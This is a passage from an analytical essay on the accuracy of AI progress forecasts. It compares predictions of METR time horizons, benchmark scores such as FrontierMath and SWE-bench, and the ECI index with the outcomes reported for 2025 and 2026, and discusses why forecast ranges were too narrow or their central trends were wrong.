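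Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is about 11.5 times the lower one. Uncertainty about the slope alone would produce almost exactly that spread, so the range makes no allowance for future shocks. With a yearly volatility of 0.5 in the logarithm of the time horizon, the upper end would be about 65 times the lower one.

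### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest ran a larger test, collecting predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about a third did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
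|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

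Of the 906 ranges, 77% contained the outcome, and 81% did for the five benchmarks. Both shares are close to the 80% the respondents were aiming for. But the 906 ranges were forecasts of only seven outcomes, all from a single year, which is too few to establish that these people's ranges would cover 80% in other years. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the coverage may have been calculated from the lower result.

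The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group's benchmark forecasts were still about as accurate as those of respondents who expected it to happen later.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Part of the overshoot came from the 24% starting figure, since Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

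An outdated baseline also explains about half of the revenue miss. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold from the year-end figure. On a natural-log scale, the outdated baseline contributes 0.31 to the miss and the underestimated growth contributes 0.33.

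### Forecasts of METR's time horizon in 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a prediction market on one of those questions. In early 2026 its traders gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under 4.5 months and a 5% chance that it would be over 7. The question resolves using a line fitted to the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months. One trader calculated that if METR measured nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be 3.7 months, based on seven models. In that case, a forecast for 2026 could resolve almost entirely on data from 2025.

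METR polled its staff informally in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question. The two probabilities imply a median slightly above 20 hours, and reaching that would take nearly three doublings in 13 months. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure.

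That doubt was reasonable. Because METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, the 32-hour question has no clear answer on the original tasks.

On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in its corrected analysis. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

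The choice of past data largely determined the original forecast. Cotra calculated what a 5-hour horizon would become in a year at three different growth rates.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The highest figure is 3.3 times the lowest, while the top of Cotra's range was only 2.7 times the bottom. The range was therefore too narrow to cover even the difference between reasonable readings of the past.

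Whether the forecast will count as a miss depends partly on measurement. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it will reach about 70 hours at the end of December 2026, far above the range. If it starts instead from 7 hours 38 minutes, METR's figure after adjusting for noisy human times, it will reach about 43 hours, just above the range. Cotra's 80th percentile also referred to the true horizon, because she doubted that METR could measure one that long.

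Other forecasters relied on the slower long-run trend too. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median AI expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The best horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, so the median expert forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, more than seven months before the end of the year, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

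### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the November 2026 ECI record

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025) recorded 18.8% on 21 December 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 40% for September. A line fitted in log-odds, which allows for the S-shape of benchmark scores, would have predicted about 70%, cutting the error in percentage points by about half. The problems were revised, so the final score is not quite comparable with the earlier ones, but the revision is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

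Forecasts of the ECI did better. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a best score of 169 at the end of the year, up from 154. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, as Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Cotra also estimated that a model with an ECI of 169 would score about 85% on FrontierMath's easier Tiers 1 to 3, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. A forecaster could therefore be right about the index and still far too low on one of its benchmarks.

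The record of 174 is above the earlier trend of about 14 points a year, but not by enough to rule that trend out. Starting from 154 in November 2025, the trend gives 168 a year later. With a volatility of 3.6 points a year, the 90% range is 162 to 173.5, so 174 is just above it. Cotra's rate of 15.5 points a year gives a range of 163 to 175, which includes the record. Uncertainty about the trend would widen both ranges.

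The timing of the rise is more surprising than its total size. In Epoch AI's September data, the record stood at about 163 in mid-August, so it rose about 11 points in three months. The earlier trend would have added about 3, and the excess is more than four standard deviations for a period that short. However, the fastest three months of any year will look unusual. The index's new statistical method may also have moved some scores in November.

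### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters who write about their own record often do so after a surprise, so the well-known cases may exaggerate how often progress beats the forecast. Some prominent forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, included a curve on which the growth of time horizons keeps speeding up. According to commenters in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), this curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, which had the longest 50% horizon that December, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the curve was about nine times too high. *AI 2027* also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75% at that point and only 80.9% by the end of the year.

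Cotra overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff members did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they also overestimated progress. They still ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 respondents overall.

An earlier review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. It measured compute by the world's top supercomputers, many of which do little AI work. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute, by contrast, was too low for 2025.

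Cotra's ten predictions about specific tasks in 2026 allow a rough check of probabilities instead of ranges. Cotra gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20% each. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged on 13 August that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones, producing a publishable mathematics result. This is consistent with the stated probabilities, which imply about four easier tasks and one harder task by the end of December. Cotra nevertheless estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

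The *State of AI Report* makes about ten yes-or-no predictions a year and grades them all, so the sample isn't chosen for its misses. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The grades can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because that requires comparing outcomes with stated probabilities.

The largest claimed overestimates are of time horizons on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared projected horizons with data from inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

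Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length, which is the time a task takes a skilled person new to the project. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times, perhaps because benchmark tasks are easier to specify and check. These results are strong evidence against reading a benchmark forecast as a forecast of useful work, but they do not prove that the benchmark forecast was wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

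### Possible reasons for the misses

Some ranges were too narrow for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. Many of the ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest did not overlap, so at most half can be right, however AI progresses. The 2025 survey suggests that not all forecasts are this overconfident, since its benchmark ranges had about the right coverage.

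Wider ranges do not help much when the central forecast comes from the wrong curve, as with Cotra's choice of a trend from 2019 to 2025 and a straight line through FrontierMath percentages. These errors grow with the forecast horizon and usually push several forecasts in the same direction.

A break in the trend also makes forecasts miss in the same direction, and may explain the fast progress of 2026. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR later estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, but its range started at 1.3, so the two estimates do not quite contradict each other. The 2024 break in the ECI had a similar effect on Ho and colleagues' hindcast, which used a cutoff a few months after the break.

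Heavy-tailed shocks fit the two largest benchmark surprises best. Minerva raised the MATH score from 7% to 50%, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, each in one step. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH and the survey's forecast for FrontierMath, both made soon after these jumps, were slightly too high. This is expected after a single large shock, whereas lastingly faster growth would have made these forecasts too low again. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such shocks occur.

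The evidence for heavy tails in the ECI is weaker. Ho and colleagues tested whether models' deviations from the fitted trend were normally distributed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant departure from normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests all rejected normality. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is relatively insensitive to extreme values, so heavy tails could explain the disagreement, but so could skewed deviations.
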